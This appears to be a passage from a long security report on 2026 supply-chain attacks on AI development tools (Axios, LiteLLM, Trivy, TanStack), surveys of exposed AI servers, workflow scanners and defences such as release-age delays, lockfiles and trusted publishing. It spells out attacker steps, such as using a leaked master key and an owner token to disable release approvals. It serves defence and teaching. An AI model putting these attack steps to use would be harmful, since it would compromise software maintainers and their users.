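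Axios 1.14.1, which installed a remote-control program, appeared at 00:21 UTC on 31 March. npm removed it at 03:15, according to VPNCentral's *Axios npm compromise traced to targeted social engineering attack, maintainer says* (2026). Meanwhile, the attacker used the stolen account to delete warnings from other users. Datadog Security Labs (2026) judged the attack unrelated to TeamPCP.

During those three hours, a GitHub Actions workflow at OpenAI downloaded and ran the malicious version. The workflow signed OpenAI's applications for Apple computers, including ChatGPT Desktop and Codex, so it had access to the certificate that shows an application comes from OpenAI. Anyone who stole that certificate could sign a malicious program as OpenAI's. The workflow also had the credentials for notarisation, the process in which Apple checks and approves applications.

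OpenAI's *Our response to the Axios developer tool compromise* (2026) concludes that the attacker probably did not get the certificate, because of when the malicious code ran and when the job received the certificate. The company found no sign of misuse but replaced the certificate. It immediately blocked new notarisations under the old certificate and scheduled its revocation for 8 May. Revoking it at once could have stopped customers from installing genuine applications or opening them for the first time.

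OpenAI said the root cause was a misconfiguration in the workflow. An action used a floating tag instead of a commit hash, and the workflow had no minimum release age, a rule that blocks package versions until a set time after their publication.

The lack of a minimum release age explains more than the unpinned action. The attacker published a new package on npm rather than moving a tag on GitHub. OpenAI does not describe how the action installed Axios, but if it installed its packages afresh on each run, pinning the action would have helped only if the pinned code also fixed the version of Axios. A one-day minimum release age would have blocked the attacker's version, which was available for less than three hours, regardless of which version the action specified.

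OpenAI then began to introduce minimum release ages across the company. In May, an attack on TanStack, a family of JavaScript libraries, reached two employees' computers that did not yet have the new controls. OpenAI's *Our response to the TanStack npm supply chain attack* (2026) announced that the company would revoke another signing certificate on 12 June. Developers' laptops install packages too, so enforcing a minimum release age only on build servers leaves the laptops exposed.

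### LiteLLM's second compromise

By 30 March, LiteLLM had introduced a new release pipeline with isolated environments, pinned its GitHub Actions, and replaced its credentials. In October, an attacker still published a malicious version, this time using LiteLLM's own pipeline.

*The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release* (Jensen and Wang, 2026), LiteLLM's own investigation, traces the attack to a mistake on 27 May. Someone committed a configuration file to a public repository, and the file contained the master key to LiteLLM's Agent Platform, an internal system for running coding agents. The team soon noticed, overwrote the commit and listed the exposed keys for revocation, but never revoked the master key. Overwriting a commit does not help once a stranger has copied it, and the key still worked when an attacker used it on 10 October, 136 days later.

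The platform's agents proposed changes to code on GitHub, so the platform needed a GitHub token. LiteLLM had given it one from the organisation owner's account, with all of the owner's rights. The attacker extracted the token and gained control of every LiteLLM repository. GitHub normally requires an owner to confirm sensitive changes with a second login factor, but tokens of this type are exempt.

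That evening the attacker added workflows to temporary branches to collect more secrets, then deleted the record of the runs. The workflows exposed tokens for two engineers with maintainer rights. The attacker also looked for keys to commercial language models.

On 21 October the attacker tried to make the release pipeline take its code from a copy of LiteLLM with a nearly identical name. The change needed an approval that the attacker could not get, so they used the owner's token to turn off the restriction. The Hacker News' *Leaked LiteLLM Master Key Let Attackers Steal GitHub Tokens* (2026) places this step between 10:08 and 11:08 UTC.

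The attacker still needed approval to publish a release. Normally, an authorised engineer starts a release and a special account tied to a physical device in LiteLLM's office approves it. The company had relaxed this rule earlier that week to get bug fixes out faster, so any engineer could approve a release that another had started. The attacker started the release with one engineer's token and approved it with the other's, and version 1.107.0 reached PyPI at about 11:40.

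Jensen and Wang concede that the attacker could have used the owner's token to remove the rule even if it hadn't been relaxed. They think the attacker used the engineers' tokens to leave fewer suspicious entries in the logs. The office device would probably have made the attack more conspicuous without preventing it. The owner's token mattered more than the relaxed rule. An agent that proposes code changes doesn't need to alter release rules, and the attacker could have done much less with a token limited to proposing changes.

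Lidor Machluf, a researcher at the security company Upwind, reported the attack at 12:06. PyPI quarantined the package at 13:23, but the malicious container images stayed available until 14:20 because LiteLLM had to wake the people with access to the image store.

Wiz counted about 49,000 downloads of the compromised LiteLLM package, according to *Popular AI tool LiteLLM says unrevoked key allowed hackers to target users* (Martin, 2026). The malicious code ran whenever Python started, even for programs that never used LiteLLM. Within about four and a half hours of the upload, the attacker was testing stolen Amazon credentials to see which AI models they gave access to. A company that learned of the attack from PyPI's quarantine had less than three hours to replace its keys before the testing began. No affected organisation has publicly confirmed a break-in.

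LiteLLM's March repairs had dealt with a malicious tool that steals publishing credentials from a build. They did little to stop someone with owner's rights over the build pipeline itself, which "built, signed and published" the malicious version (LiteLLM, 2026). Because the signature was genuine, checking it would not have revealed the attack.

Both LiteLLM compromises involved a failure to revoke a credential that someone already knew was exposed. Aqua Security left some of Trivy's credentials valid in March, and LiteLLM overlooked its master key in May. Cline had earlier deleted the wrong npm token. Grafana Labs' *Post incident review for TanStack npm supply chain ransom incident* reports that after the May attack the company believed it had replaced every credential involved, but had missed one. A team replacing credentials in a hurry needs a complete list of them, and has to check afterwards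 that each old one no longer works.

### What a one-day wait would have stopped

All the malicious packages in these cases disappeared from PyPI and npm within hours. A package installer set to ignore releases less than a day old would not have installed them. That setting does not normally apply to actions, container images or programs downloaded directly.

| Malicious release | Time available | Would a one-day rule in the package installer have refused it? |
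|---|---|---|
| Moved trivy-action tags, 19–20 March | About 12 hours | No, it does not check action tags |
| Trivy 0.69.4 program, 19 March | About 3 hours 20 minutes | No, users download it directly |
| Trivy container images, 19–23 March | Up to 3 days 7 hours, over several versions | No, it does not check images |
| LiteLLM 1.82.7 and 1.82.8, 24 March | About 40 minutes | Yes |
| Axios 1.14.1, 31 March | About 2 hours 55 minutes | Yes |
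| LiteLLM 1.107.0 package, 21 October | About 1 hour 45 minutes | Yes |
| LiteLLM 1.107.0 container images, 21 October | About 2 hours 35 minutes | No, it does not check images |

Even by PyPI's longer estimate, a rule against installing releases less than a day old would have blocked the March LiteLLM release. The Axios attacker also first published a helper package ahead of time, at 05:57 UTC on 30 March, presumably so that it would look less suspicious by the time Axios depended on it. npm removed it less than 22 hours later, so a one-day rule would have blocked it too, but a twelve-hour rule might not have.

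Pinning a dependency to a hash protects against moved tags, but a waiting period does not. A trivy-action version tag could be years old while the code behind it was minutes old. A tool that checked commit dates would also have failed, because the attackers had copied the old dates.

The figure for Trivy's images is the period Docker gave for four labels combined, including "latest". The two images published on 22 March were available for less than a day. But a build that fetched "latest" every night could have received a malicious image on more than one night, so waiting a day between fetches would not have helped.

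A minimum release age also delays fixes. PyPI gives three days as an example and advises companies to scan for known vulnerabilities so that urgent updates do not wait. Dependabot and Renovate, two tools that propose updates automatically, ignore the waiting period for security updates by default. A day's delay often does little harm. For example, when attacks on MLflow's webhook flaw began in August, the corrected version had been out for more than two weeks.

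### If everyone waits

A delay works only if someone detects the attack before the delay ends. Willison calls waiting "our best defense right now", but describes it as hoping that somebody else will spot the attack. If every company waited a day, nobody would install a malicious version on its first day, and the first complaints might not arrive until the second, when companies would start installing it.

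The March attack on LiteLLM gives this objection some support, because crashes on early users' machines helped expose it. PyPI received 13 reports from worried users, the first of them 1 hour and 19 minutes after the upload. A bug in the malicious code caused the crashes, and *litellm Supply Chain Attack* (weihaoqu, 2026) argues that without the bug, the code might have gone unnoticed for days or weeks.

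Automated scanners, however, can detect malicious packages without waiting for users to install them. Security companies download new packages as soon as they appear and look for suspicious changes. One of them, Koi, reports in *axios compromised* (2026) that its scanner flagged both malicious Axios versions within minutes, partly because they had a new dependency.

Koi has an interest in advertising its scanner, but the case shows why users still need to delay installing new versions. However quickly the scanner found the first malicious version, npm took almost three hours to remove it. PyPI has tried to shorten that gap by giving more weight to reports from trusted researchers, which can trigger an automatic quarantine. PyPI used this process to remove a malicious version of Telnyx, another package attacked in March, but the removal still came 3 hours and 42 minutes after the upload.

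The objection therefore holds for attacks that only users can detect, but it is much weaker for attacks that scanners can detect. Nobody knows how common the first kind is. The short exposure times in the table come from attacks that people noticed, and a less noticeable attack could go undetected for longer than any practical waiting period. Waiting would not leave a company worse off in that case, because it would otherwise have installed the malicious version sooner.

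### What a hash leaves open

Pinning a dependency to a hash keeps its code from changing but doesn't make that code safe, so an engineer who pins a malicious commit will run the malicious code every time.

A GitHub fork shares its stored code with the original project, so GitHub will supply a commit from a stranger's fork when a workflow requests it under the original project's name, even if the project never accepted it. According to *Trivy Supply Chain Compromise* (ramimac, 2026), the Trivy attackers used this to make a commit that seemed to come from GitHub's own checkout action. The commit carried a well-known programmer's name and fetched malicious code into the Trivy build.

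In November 2026 The Hacker News described this as a way around pinning, and reported that attackers had used the technique again in May against issues-helper, an action for managing GitHub issues. The article promotes a webinar on the subject, and its headline overstates the problem. A team that had already pinned a genuine commit stayed safe, because nobody can change what that hash refers to. The risk is in adding or updating a hash. The Trivy attackers labelled their commit as a security fix, and a reviewer who sees one 40-character string replace another has little reason to suspect it. GitHub lets organisations require hashes in all their workflows, but that rule checks only the reference's format, not whether the commit belongs to the project.

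A hash also covers only the action that the workflow names. If that action calls another by a floating tag, the second action can still change. Some actions build a container image each time they run, and the build may install the newest package versions. The payments company could pin every action in its workflow and still run code written after its engineers reviewed the workflow.

GitHub's workflow lockfiles, which became generally available on 28 October 2026, close part of this gap. A lockfile records the exact commit of every action a workflow uses, including actions called by other actions, and GitHub runs those commits even if a tag moves. Engineers can keep readable version numbers in the workflow itself, which Heaton considers an advantage over rows of hashes. Each recorded commit must also exist on a branch of the action's own repository, not only in a fork.

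That check would not stop an attacker who can write to the real repository, as Trivy's attackers could. Lockfiles also don't pin the packages that an action downloads while it runs, and they do not yet work on GitHub Enterprise Server, which companies host themselves. GitHub warns that locking a dependency "does not determine whether the dependency itself is safe".

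## How misconfigurations are found and how common they are

Each method of finding misconfigurations needs different access and misses different things. An engineer can find a floating tag by reading a workflow file, but the file will not show whether the company's Ray dashboard is open to the internet. To check that, someone has to try the dashboard's address from outside the company's network.

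| Method | What the tester needs | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Internet-wide scan | Public internet addresses | Which tools answer a stranger | Tools on internal networks, and weaknesses behind a login |
| Static check of workflow files | The files | Risky triggers, floating tags, outsiders' text in commands | Settings stored elsewhere, such as GitHub's approval rule |
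| Audit of platform settings | An account that can read the settings | Departures from the maker's advice | Risks the maker has not listed |
| Cloud or Kubernetes posture check | Read access to the cloud account or cluster | Public addresses and overly broad identities | Mistakes in the tool's own code and pipelines |
| Authorised attack exercise | The owner's permission and skilled staff | Whether several weaknesses add up to a working attack | Routes the team did not try |
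| Decoy server | An imitation of a real tool, open to the internet | What attackers try | How many real tools are open |

### Scans from outside

Search engines such as Shodan and Censys continually connect to public internet addresses and record which programs answer. In February 2026 Wiz used Shodan to find 3,074 LiteLLM gateways and tested whether they accepted the example master key from the setup guide. The Hacker News reports that 294 (9.6%) did. On 191 of those, the operator had set no key, so the gateway would have accepted anything. The other 103 still used the example key, so upgrading alone would not have protected them.

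This is stronger evidence than most surveys offer, because Wiz tested whether a stranger could get in, but it covers only gateways on the public internet. Shriki reports that about a third of the cloud environments in Wiz's data contain LiteLLM. Many of those installations are presumably internal, so the share of all gateways that strangers can enter is probably well below one in ten. Wiz also sells a service that looks for exposed AI tools, so it benefits from alarming results.

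Mysterium VPN, which sells private internet connections, counted 36,769 exposed AI endpoints, the addresses at which programs accept requests. According to Paganini (2026), in *The AI Supply Chain Has a Security Problem*, only 2% had an HTTP authentication gate, which refuses web requests that arrive without credentials. The other 98% were not necessarily open to strangers, because many tools send their login page to every visitor and check the password afterwards.

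Intruder, which sells vulnerability scanning, tested access more directly. It picked more than 5,000 exposed servers that listed a model and ran Ollama, a program for hosting language models on one's own machine. It sent each server the word "Hello", and 31% replied, which shows that anyone could have used the models on those servers.

Intruder sees a rising trend, because Cisco had found only 18% of exposed servers open in this way in September 2025. But the two percentages cannot show whether the problem grew, because the companies calculated them differently. Cisco, which also sells security products, found just over 1,100 Ollama servers, according to Tailscale's *Finding 1,000 exposed AI servers took researchers 10 minutes* (2025). About 20% hosted models that strangers could use, and the other 80% had no model available. Cisco counted those empty servers in its total, whereas Intruder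 left them out.

### Decoys in the count

Wiz searched for LiteLLM instances again in August 2026 and found more than 85,000, almost 28 times as many as in February. Most of them appeared to be decoys or test systems, so Wiz considers the two counts not comparable. There is no current figure for genuine LiteLLM gateways. Most of the open Airflow pages that Reflectiz found were also decoys.

Decoys can distort percentages as well as totals. Suppose 5,000 of the 85,000 gateways are genuine and 9.6% of those accept the example key. If every decoy also accepts it, to attract attackers, about 95% of gateways will appear open in a scan. If every decoy rejects it, 0.6% will. Researchers can remove obvious decoys, such as a single address that seems to run dozens of unrelated products, but a well-made decoy is hard to tell from a careless company's server.

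Counts can also rise because a search engine improves. The newsletter insecurestack reports in *EU's exposed AI infrastructure* that the same Shodan query for Ollama returned 1,139 servers in September 2025 and more than 25,000 in April 2026. Part of the increase came from better indexing. Insecurestack also directly contacted a sample of 254 servers in nine EU countries, which gives better evidence about those servers than the Shodan total does.

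### How far a tester may go

An open port shows only that a program accepts connections. A tester can learn more by reading the page the program serves, sending it a request or trying a password, but each step intrudes further on someone else's system.

Anyone who connects to an MCP server that requires no login can ask for a list of its tools, as Censys' *MCP Servers on the Internet* explains. The list may show that the server can read files or query a database. To prove that a tool works, a tester would have to use it, and might then see a company's private data. 404 Media's *Thousands of Internal AI Training Datasets, Tools Exposed to Anyone* accordingly reports only that thousands of open machine-learning tools were "potentially exposing sensitive data".

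Researchers differ in how far they go when testing exposed systems that belong to others. Reflectiz read what open Airflow pages displayed but tried no passwords. Intruder ran a one-word prompt on other people's computers. Wiz tested a published example key that works as an administrator's credential.

Trying a password on someone else's server without permission is illegal and unethical, even if the password is in a public manual. The UK's Computer Misuse Act 1990, for example, makes it an offence to knowingly gain unauthorised access to a computer, even if no damage follows. The server's owner may also have to treat the test as a break-in. Wiz's survey is informative, but other researchers should not take it as permission to do the same.

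Surveys that respect this limit will miss some open systems, such as Airflow pages that accept a quick-start password. Only the operator can safely check for those.

### Checking workflow files

A static scanner checks a workflow file for known mistakes without running it. *Unpacking Security Scanners for GitHub Actions Workflows* (Fares, Gamage and Baudry, 2026) compared nine open-source scanners on 2,722 workflows. The workflows came from 388 popular repositories belonging to nine large technology companies, including Google, Microsoft and Nvidia.

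Two team members separately labelled 54 of the workflows by hand to measure accuracy, and a third settled their disagreements. They found 448 weaknesses, and only four workflows had none. Of the weaknesses, 330 were unpinned dependencies and only three involved a privileged trigger such as pull_request_target.

Two of the scanners, zizmor and poutine, both look for seven of the ten kinds of weakness in the study. The hand-labelled sample contained 71 weaknesses of those kinds. Zizmor found 59% of them (about 42), but only 23% of its warnings were correct, so it also raised about 140 false alarms. Poutine found only 11% (about eight), but 57% of its warnings were correct, with about six false alarms.

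The tools rank differently depending on the task. For unpinned dependencies, all of zizmor's warnings were correct, but it found only 14% of the cases. Scorecard, which checks a repository's general security, found 98% of the cases, and 89% of its warnings were correct.

Fares and colleagues recommend poutine and actionlint as part of a basic set-up. Actionlint mainly catches errors that could stop a workflow from running properly. Poutine produces few false alarms, so engineers are less likely to ignore it. But it missed almost nine in ten weaknesses, so a clean report from it is poor evidence of safety. A team with time to sort through false alarms would learn more from zizmor, which takes about a tenth of a second per workflow. The percentages are rough because the sample was small and the scanner versions date from June 2025 or earlier.

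The scanners' results differed even more across the full set of workflows. Scorecard reported 5 places where someone could inject a command, while zizmor reported 1,778. Zizmor flags every placeholder that GitHub fills in where code will run, but scorecard looks for a much narrower pattern. One scanner for unpinned actions also counted commented-out lines.

The number of warnings is a poor measure of how insecure a project is. *Automatic Security Assessment of GitHub Actions Workflows* (Benedetti, Verderame and Merlo, 2022) reported 24,905 security issues in 50 open-source projects, almost 500 per project. If each one gave an attacker a way in, break-ins would be far more common than they are, so most of the warnings must concern weaker protection rather than a direct way in.

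Some dangerous settings are stored outside the workflow file. For example, the approval rule that helped PyTorch's attackers is in the repository's settings on GitHub. Current scanners also mostly check only the actions that a workflow names, not the actions that those call. Fares and colleagues left out Gato-X, which looks for ways an intruder could gain more privileges, because they class it as a tool for attack exercises. Such a tool suits a team that wants to know which weaknesses an attacker could exploit.

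Scanners for passwords and keys also raise false alarms. *Secrets That Survive Everything* (2026) tested nine scanners on web applications containing 194 known credentials. The best overall found 78% of the credentials, and 86% of its warnings were correct. Another produced 1,402 false alarms. The results may differ for pipelines, where a password is more likely to be in a DAG or a notebook than in a web page's code.

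### The missing figures for machine-learning projects

No published study seems to measure how often the workflows of machine-learning projects contain these weaknesses. Fares and colleagues cite an older study of 447,000 workflows from across GitHub, which found that 99.8% ran with excessive privileges. Because nearly every workflow had this problem, its presence does not help separate dangerous projects from harmless ones.

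The closest studies measure something else:

- *Developers' Perception of GitHub Actions* (2023) describes early research by Calefato and colleagues on 397 GitHub Actions workflows. They found that very few open-source machine-learning projects used GitHub Actions, but they studied which tasks the projects automated, not how securely.
- *Demystifying and Detecting Agentic Workflow Injection Vulnerabilities in GitHub Actions* (2026) collected 13,392 workflows that call AI-assisted actions. An online shop whose agent sorts bug reports would qualify, while a machine-learning library without an agent would not.
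- *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (2026) ran code scanners on repositories that share models. The scanner Semgrep flagged 4.6% of those on Hugging Face. The study covers the code supplied with models, not the workflows that build and release them.

Machine-learning projects could well be misconfigured more often than average, because many run tests on their own hardware. PyTorch and TensorFlow both had misconfigurations involving such hardware, but two famous projects are too few to show how common the problem is.

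### Checks from inside the company

Databricks' Security Analysis Tool compares the settings of a customer's workspaces with Databricks' recommendations. It can find problems that no outsider could see, such as a risky cluster mode or an old token, but only if someone has already recognised the risk. In 2022, for example, a check based on Databricks' own advice could have flagged the deprecated legacy global scripts, but would probably have accepted cluster-scoped scripts on DBFS.

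A posture check examines the cloud account or Kubernetes cluster around a tool. Microsoft sells one that sends an alert when someone creates or changes a load balancer that exposes an AI application. Such an alert could have warned a Mage AI user as soon as the installer made the tool public. A posture check can also read the permissions of the tool's account, so it can tell an open page with little access from one that controls the whole cluster. The check would not find the flaw in the payments company's date field, because that flaw is in the DAG's code.

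Microsoft also reports, based on data from this product, that 15% of remote MCP servers, which clients reach over a network, are "severely insecure" and let people without a login use sensitive internal data and functions. It does not say how many servers it examined, when, or what made one "severely" insecure. The product's customers may also be more careful than companies that do not buy it, or may have more to protect. The figure makes it plausible that open MCP servers are common, but it is weak evidence about the typical company.

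### Attack exercises and decoys

Authorised attack exercises show whether separate weaknesses combine into a working attack. A system's owner can hire a team to attack it or run a bug bounty, which pays outsiders to report flaws within set rules. Praetorian, which sells such testing, describes a campaign against GitHub Actions misconfigurations that produced dozens of reports and more than $250,000 in bounties. Companies rarely pay for harmless warnings, so the bounties are good evidence that many of the findings were serious. The bounties do not show how common the weaknesses are, because researchers choose promising targets and say little about those where they found nothing. IBM's MLOKit lets a security team run similar exercises on model registries.

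On Wiz's decoy LiteLLM servers, attackers copied the master key from the running program's memory because it wasn't stored on disk. An attacker on another decoy hid a cryptocurrency miner in a folder with the same name as one that the coding tool Claude Code creates. These details show that attackers know AI tools well. Wiz saw the commands that attackers tried to make AI agents run, but had to reconstruct the prompts they used.

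Figures from decoys also need careful reading. Zenity Labs' *A Read-Only Account is All it Takes to Own a LiteLLM Server* reports about 3,900 requests to LiteLLM's administration functions from 73 internet addresses, an average of 53 each. A few automated tools could have sent most of them. Amazon's decoys recorded attackers using an AI tool called ARTEX to hunt for API keys on LiteLLM and Dify, a platform for building AI applications. Application Security Standards' *AI Agents Target LiteLLM and Dify for API Keys* notes that this evidence comes from decoys, not from any victim's investigation.

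Wiz advises companies to treat "unauthenticated on the internet" as "compromised", which is a sensible precaution for an operator who finds an open tool.

### An audit of the nightly retraining

Suppose two engineers at the payments company audit the fraud pipeline with permission from each system's owner. For each tool, they check who can reach it, what those users can make it run, and which credentials it holds. Because their company owns the systems, they can try default passwords, which an outside researcher should not do.

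| Setting checked | Evidence | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Outsiders' access to the public library's tests | GitHub requires approval for every outsider, and the tests run without secrets on GitHub's own machines | Safe |
| Versions of actions in the private build | A scanner reports five floating tags, but one is in a disabled line | Unsafe in four places |
| Key to the image store | The workflow gives it to the whole job, including the vulnerability scanner | Unsafe |
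| Airflow's login | The page does not load from outside; in the office it requires a login and rejects the quick-start passwords | Safe |
| Airflow's message broker | It accepts a connection from an analyst's laptop without a password | Unsafe |
| Date field for reruns | The DAG puts the typed date into a shell command | Unsafe |
| Ray's login | It is off, but connections from the office and the internet fail | Safe only while the firewall rules stay as they are |
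| Training job's cloud identity | It can replace existing models, although upload records show that the job only adds new ones | Broader than necessary |
| MLflow's webhooks | The server runs version 3.15.0 and requires a login | Safe from the known webhook flaw |
| LiteLLM's master key | The gateway refuses the example key and requests without a key | Safe |
| Records of model downloads | The storage logs record uploads but not downloads | Past theft cannot be ruled out |

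No single method would have found everything on this list. An internet scan would have found nothing wrong, because all the unsafe settings are inside the company. The workflow scanner found the floating tags but could not inspect the broker. The engineers found the date-field problem by reading the DAG.

They rank the broker first because anyone on the office network can reach it, and a task inserted there would run on a worker with access to the transaction database's password. The date field comes next because it gives the same access, but fewer people can use it. The floating tags are less urgent because an attacker would first have to take over somebody else's repository, though a successful attack could reach the key to the image store.

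The engineers also turn on download logging. They can now investigate any suspected theft that happens later, but they have no way to tell whether somebody copied the fraud model last month.

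## Defences and what each would have stopped

The engineers who audited the fraud pipeline can fix its worst settings in an afternoon. They can put a password on Airflow's message broker, make the DAG treat the typed date as plain text, and give the image-store key only to the job that uploads the image. The other defences take longer to set up, and some slow the company's work every day, so the engineers need to know which attacks each one stops.

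### Who can reach the tool

A tool needs both a private network address and a login, because either can fail. The private address stops strangers from reaching a flawed login page, and the login stops an attacker who has taken over an office laptop. Together they would have stopped the ShadowRay attacks and the break-ins at Mage AI's users, but they do little against an attacker with a valid account, such as the ordinary user in the Databricks test.

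The security of a build service depends on who can start a job. GitHub (2026) announced on 2 November that it would block pull_request_target by default from 2 December. Attackers had used that event to break into Ultralytics, Trivy and TanStack. Projects that turn the event back on face the same risk again. The change also does not affect agents like Cline's, which started whenever somebody opened an issue.

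### Separate machines for tests, scans and releases

A disposable runner is a machine that the build service creates for one job and deletes afterwards. If tests, scans and releases each run on their own disposable runner, a malicious package in the tests cannot search the release job's memory or leave a program on the machine that the release job will use. After the March attack, Dholakia and Jaff planned to divide LiteLLM's pipeline this way, into unit tests, integration tests, security scans and publishing.

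The separation fails if the jobs share something that both can change. *TanStack Supply Chain Attack and How to Lock Down GitHub Actions* (Ritter, 2026) describes how an outsider's pull request got code into a more trusted job at TanStack in May 2026 by poisoning a cache. OWASP's *GitHub Actions Security Cheat Sheet* therefore advises projects to turn off all caching in release workflows. Releases then take longer because the job has to download every package again.

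Separate machines protect the credentials but not the contents of the release. If a malicious package alters the program during the build, even a perfectly isolated release job will publish the altered program.

Using a clean machine for each test run slows AI projects more than most, because the machine has to fetch large datasets and models each time. Many projects keep these files on their own GPU servers so that tests can start at once. OWASP warns against keeping any sensitive data on self-hosted runners, because anyone who can start a workflow can access it, and advises limiting which internal systems the runners can reach. A project could keep public test data on its runners and store customer data elsewhere.

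### Lockfiles in practice

GitHub's workflow lockfiles are available on its Free, Team and Enterprise Cloud plans. A company can adopt them one workflow at a time. Once the company has added a workflow, GitHub requires an entry for every action that workflow uses. Administrators can also make lockfiles compulsory across an organisation.

songmu (2026), in *GitHub Actions の lockfile対応*, a developer's guide in Japanese, sees no reason for users to do without them, although GitHub is still settling some details for people who publish actions. Locked versions grow old, so songmu recommends updating them through Dependabot. Its proposals run with restricted permissions, so a malicious new version would find fewer secrets during the tests. Teams also have to change how a workflow refers to other files in its own repository. With the old form, GitHub may use whatever copy the job has fetched, and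 the lockfile may not apply properly.

A lockfile would have protected a GitHub workflow from the moved Trivy tags, but it would not have helped LiteLLM in March, because LiteLLM ran Trivy on CircleCI.

### Signed models and build records

A digital signature shows that a file has not changed since someone signed it. Sigstore, a free signing service, removes the need to guard a permanent signing key. The signing program proves its identity, for example as a particular GitHub workflow, and receives a certificate that lasts ten minutes. Sigstore then records the signature in a public log, where the project's owner can notice signatures that nobody in the project made.

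Build provenance is a record of which repository, commit and workflow produced a file. SLSA, a framework from the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF), grades how reliable these records are. Level 1 requires a record to exist, and level 2 requires a hosted build service to sign it. Level 3 also requires the service to prevent builds from influencing each other, including through caches, and to keep the signing key out of reach of the build's steps. The Ultralytics attack shows why level 3 matters, since the first malicious releases had valid records even though they were built using a poisoned cache.

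OpenSSF's model-signing project, which published version 1.0 in April 2025, applies the same technique to models. It lists a hash of every file in a model and signs the list. At the payments company, a separate job could sign the new fraud model after it passes its tests, and the serving tool could reject any model without that signature. If an intruder with write access to the storage bucket then swapped the file behind a registry entry, the serving tool would reject it.

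The protection from model signing depends on who can sign. If the training job signs its own models, an intruder on the training cluster can sign a malicious one. A signature, like any check of the model file, also can't reveal poisoned training data. Signing provides no protection if the serving tool loads unsigned models.

### Secrets managers and short-lived credentials

A secrets manager is a central store from which programs fetch passwords when they need them. When the nightly job needs the transaction database, it presents its workload identity to the store, which checks it, logs the request and returns the password. The DAG contains only the password's name. This would have prevented many of the leaks that Fishbein and Sahar found in Airflow code and Variables.

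An intruder who can run commands in a job can request passwords from the secrets manager just as the job does. *Gheist* (McCarthy and Ramati, October 2026), a report for Wiz, describes attackers who stole credentials from companies' build workflows. Hours later, somebody used cloud credentials from the same companies to list the contents of Amazon's secrets manager. A company can limit the damage by giving each job access only to its own passwords. Some secrets managers can also create a new database login for each run and delete it afterwards, so a copied password soon stops working.

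A build job may not need a stored password, because GitHub can issue the job a signed identity token that the cloud provider exchanges for a temporary credential. The provider can first check the organisation, repository, workflow or user, according to GitHub's advice on securing workflows.

Those checks have to be narrow. The Gheist attackers created new branches in private repositories, and the victims' own workflows ran on those branches and obtained Amazon roles. A role that accepts every branch of a repository also accepts any branch an intruder creates. If the roles had accepted only the main branch, Amazon would have refused these requests.

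### Trusted publishing

In trusted publishing, a package index decides whether to accept a release based on which workflow sent it. A maintainer first registers the package's repository and workflow with an index such as PyPI. When the workflow runs, it gets an identity token from GitHub and sends it to PyPI. PyPI checks GitHub's signature, compares the token with the registration and returns a publishing token that expires after 15 minutes. GitHub works with OpenSSF to support trusted publishing, and npm, PyPI and several other indexes offer it.

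The project no longer has a permanent publishing token for an attacker to steal, as long as it deletes its old ones. Ultralytics had left an old token valid, and the attacker used it. GitHub's account of its 2026 security changes calls removing permanent credentials from pipelines "the number one thing you can do" to disrupt such attacks.

An attacker who steals a temporary token can use it until it expires. At TanStack, the attacker took identity tokens from the runner's memory and used them to publish 84 malicious versions of 42 packages. Trusted publishing therefore works best with an isolated release job, where no outsider's code is running when the job receives the token.

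### Approval by a second person

If a release needs approval from a second person, an attacker has to control two people's accounts or wait for a colleague to approve the malicious release. The rule helps only if the attacker can't bypass it. In March, LiteLLM's stolen token could upload straight to PyPI, so an approval step in LiteLLM's own pipeline would not have stopped the upload. In October, the attacker had an owner's token that could have removed the rule.

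Since May 2026, npm has offered an approval step in its registry. A new version waits there until a maintainer approves it with a second login factor, so a credential stolen from a pipeline is not enough to publish. Projects have to switch this on, and it doesn't require a second person if the maintainer who wrote the release can also approve it.

Automation can also undermine the approval of code changes. Wiz's *How to Harden GitHub Actions* recommends switching off the GitHub setting that lets workflows create and approve pull requests. The PyTorch researchers had described a similar danger, in which an attacker could use one stolen bot account to propose a change and another to approve it.

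If someone at the payments company had to approve a new fraud model every night, after a few weeks they would probably approve it without looking. The company would do better to have a second engineer review changes to the training code and the tests. Those tests should then block any model that misses more fraud at a particular merchant than the current model does.

### Genuine workflow, hijacked operator

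The main criticism of trusted publishing and provenance is that they show which workflow made a release, but not whether the person running it was honest or in control. Adventures in Nodeland's *Why “Trusted Publishing” Can’t Save Us from Social Engineering* (2026) uses the Axios attack to make this argument. Its author, who maintains JavaScript packages, received the same kind of fake Slack invitation and a request to install "review software", but did not install it. At Axios, the attackers published through the maintainer's live browser sessions, so npm could not distinguish them from the maintainer.

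The record produced by trusted publishing names a repository, a commit and a workflow, so an attacker who publishes directly from a stolen browser session does not get one. The newsletter argues that if Axios had used trusted publishing, the malicious version would have carried a valid record in the maintainer's name, but to get that record the attacker would have had to put the code through the project's repository. This would have left a commit, and a reviewer might have seen it. Although someone in control of a maintainer's computer could probably have done that, it would have taken more steps and left more evidence.

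LiteLLM's October release supports the criticism better, because the company's own pipeline built and signed it for the attacker.

The newsletter also calls provenance "worse than useless" in such cases, because it makes a malicious package look trustworthy. That is true only for users who treat the record as proof of safety and drop their other checks. For everyone else, the record still exposes a release that bypassed the pipeline, as it did in the second round at Ultralytics.

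Its proposals are more persuasive than its verdict. One is for npm to flag a release from a device the maintainer has never used, or from a session less than an hour old, much as banks flag unusual payments. Another is to require two maintainers to approve every release of the most popular 0.1% of packages. Requiring a second approval would probably have stopped the Axios release, though the same attackers were approaching many maintainers and might have fooled two from one project. Packages with a single maintainer would have to recruit another.

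In June, npm began making high-impact accounts read-only for 72 hours after someone changes the email address or uses a recovery code. This gives a maintainer time to recover a stolen account, but an attacker who already has a live session may not need to take either step.

### What official guidance asks for

US agencies recommended most of these defences before the attacks described here. In June 2023, the NSA and CISA published *Defending Continuous Integration/Continuous Delivery (CI/CD) Environments*, which advises companies to minimise long-term credentials, require two people for every code update, divide up their networks and keep audit logs. NIST's 2024 guide to supply-chain security in CI/CD pipelines recommends running builds on isolated, hardened machines and producing signed evidence of how each build ran. Another 2024 NIST document, on generative AI, recommends that developers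 protect model weights from tampering and confirm the integrity of training data before using it.

This guidance is voluntary for most private companies. It also does not settle the questions that companies argue about most internally, such as how long to wait before adopting a new package version or who may skip the second approval in an emergency.

### The hijacked accounts of autumn 2026

In autumn 2026, three campaigns planted workflows that steal credentials, using the GitHub accounts of real developers.

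| Campaign | Active from | Compromised accounts | Reach | Did the workflows run? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GhostAction, second wave | 31 August | More than 500 from 7 October | Tens of thousands of repositories | Yes, in affected public repositories |
| Gheist | 15 September | More than 850 | More than 13,500 planted branches | Yes in private repositories, no in the public ones checked |
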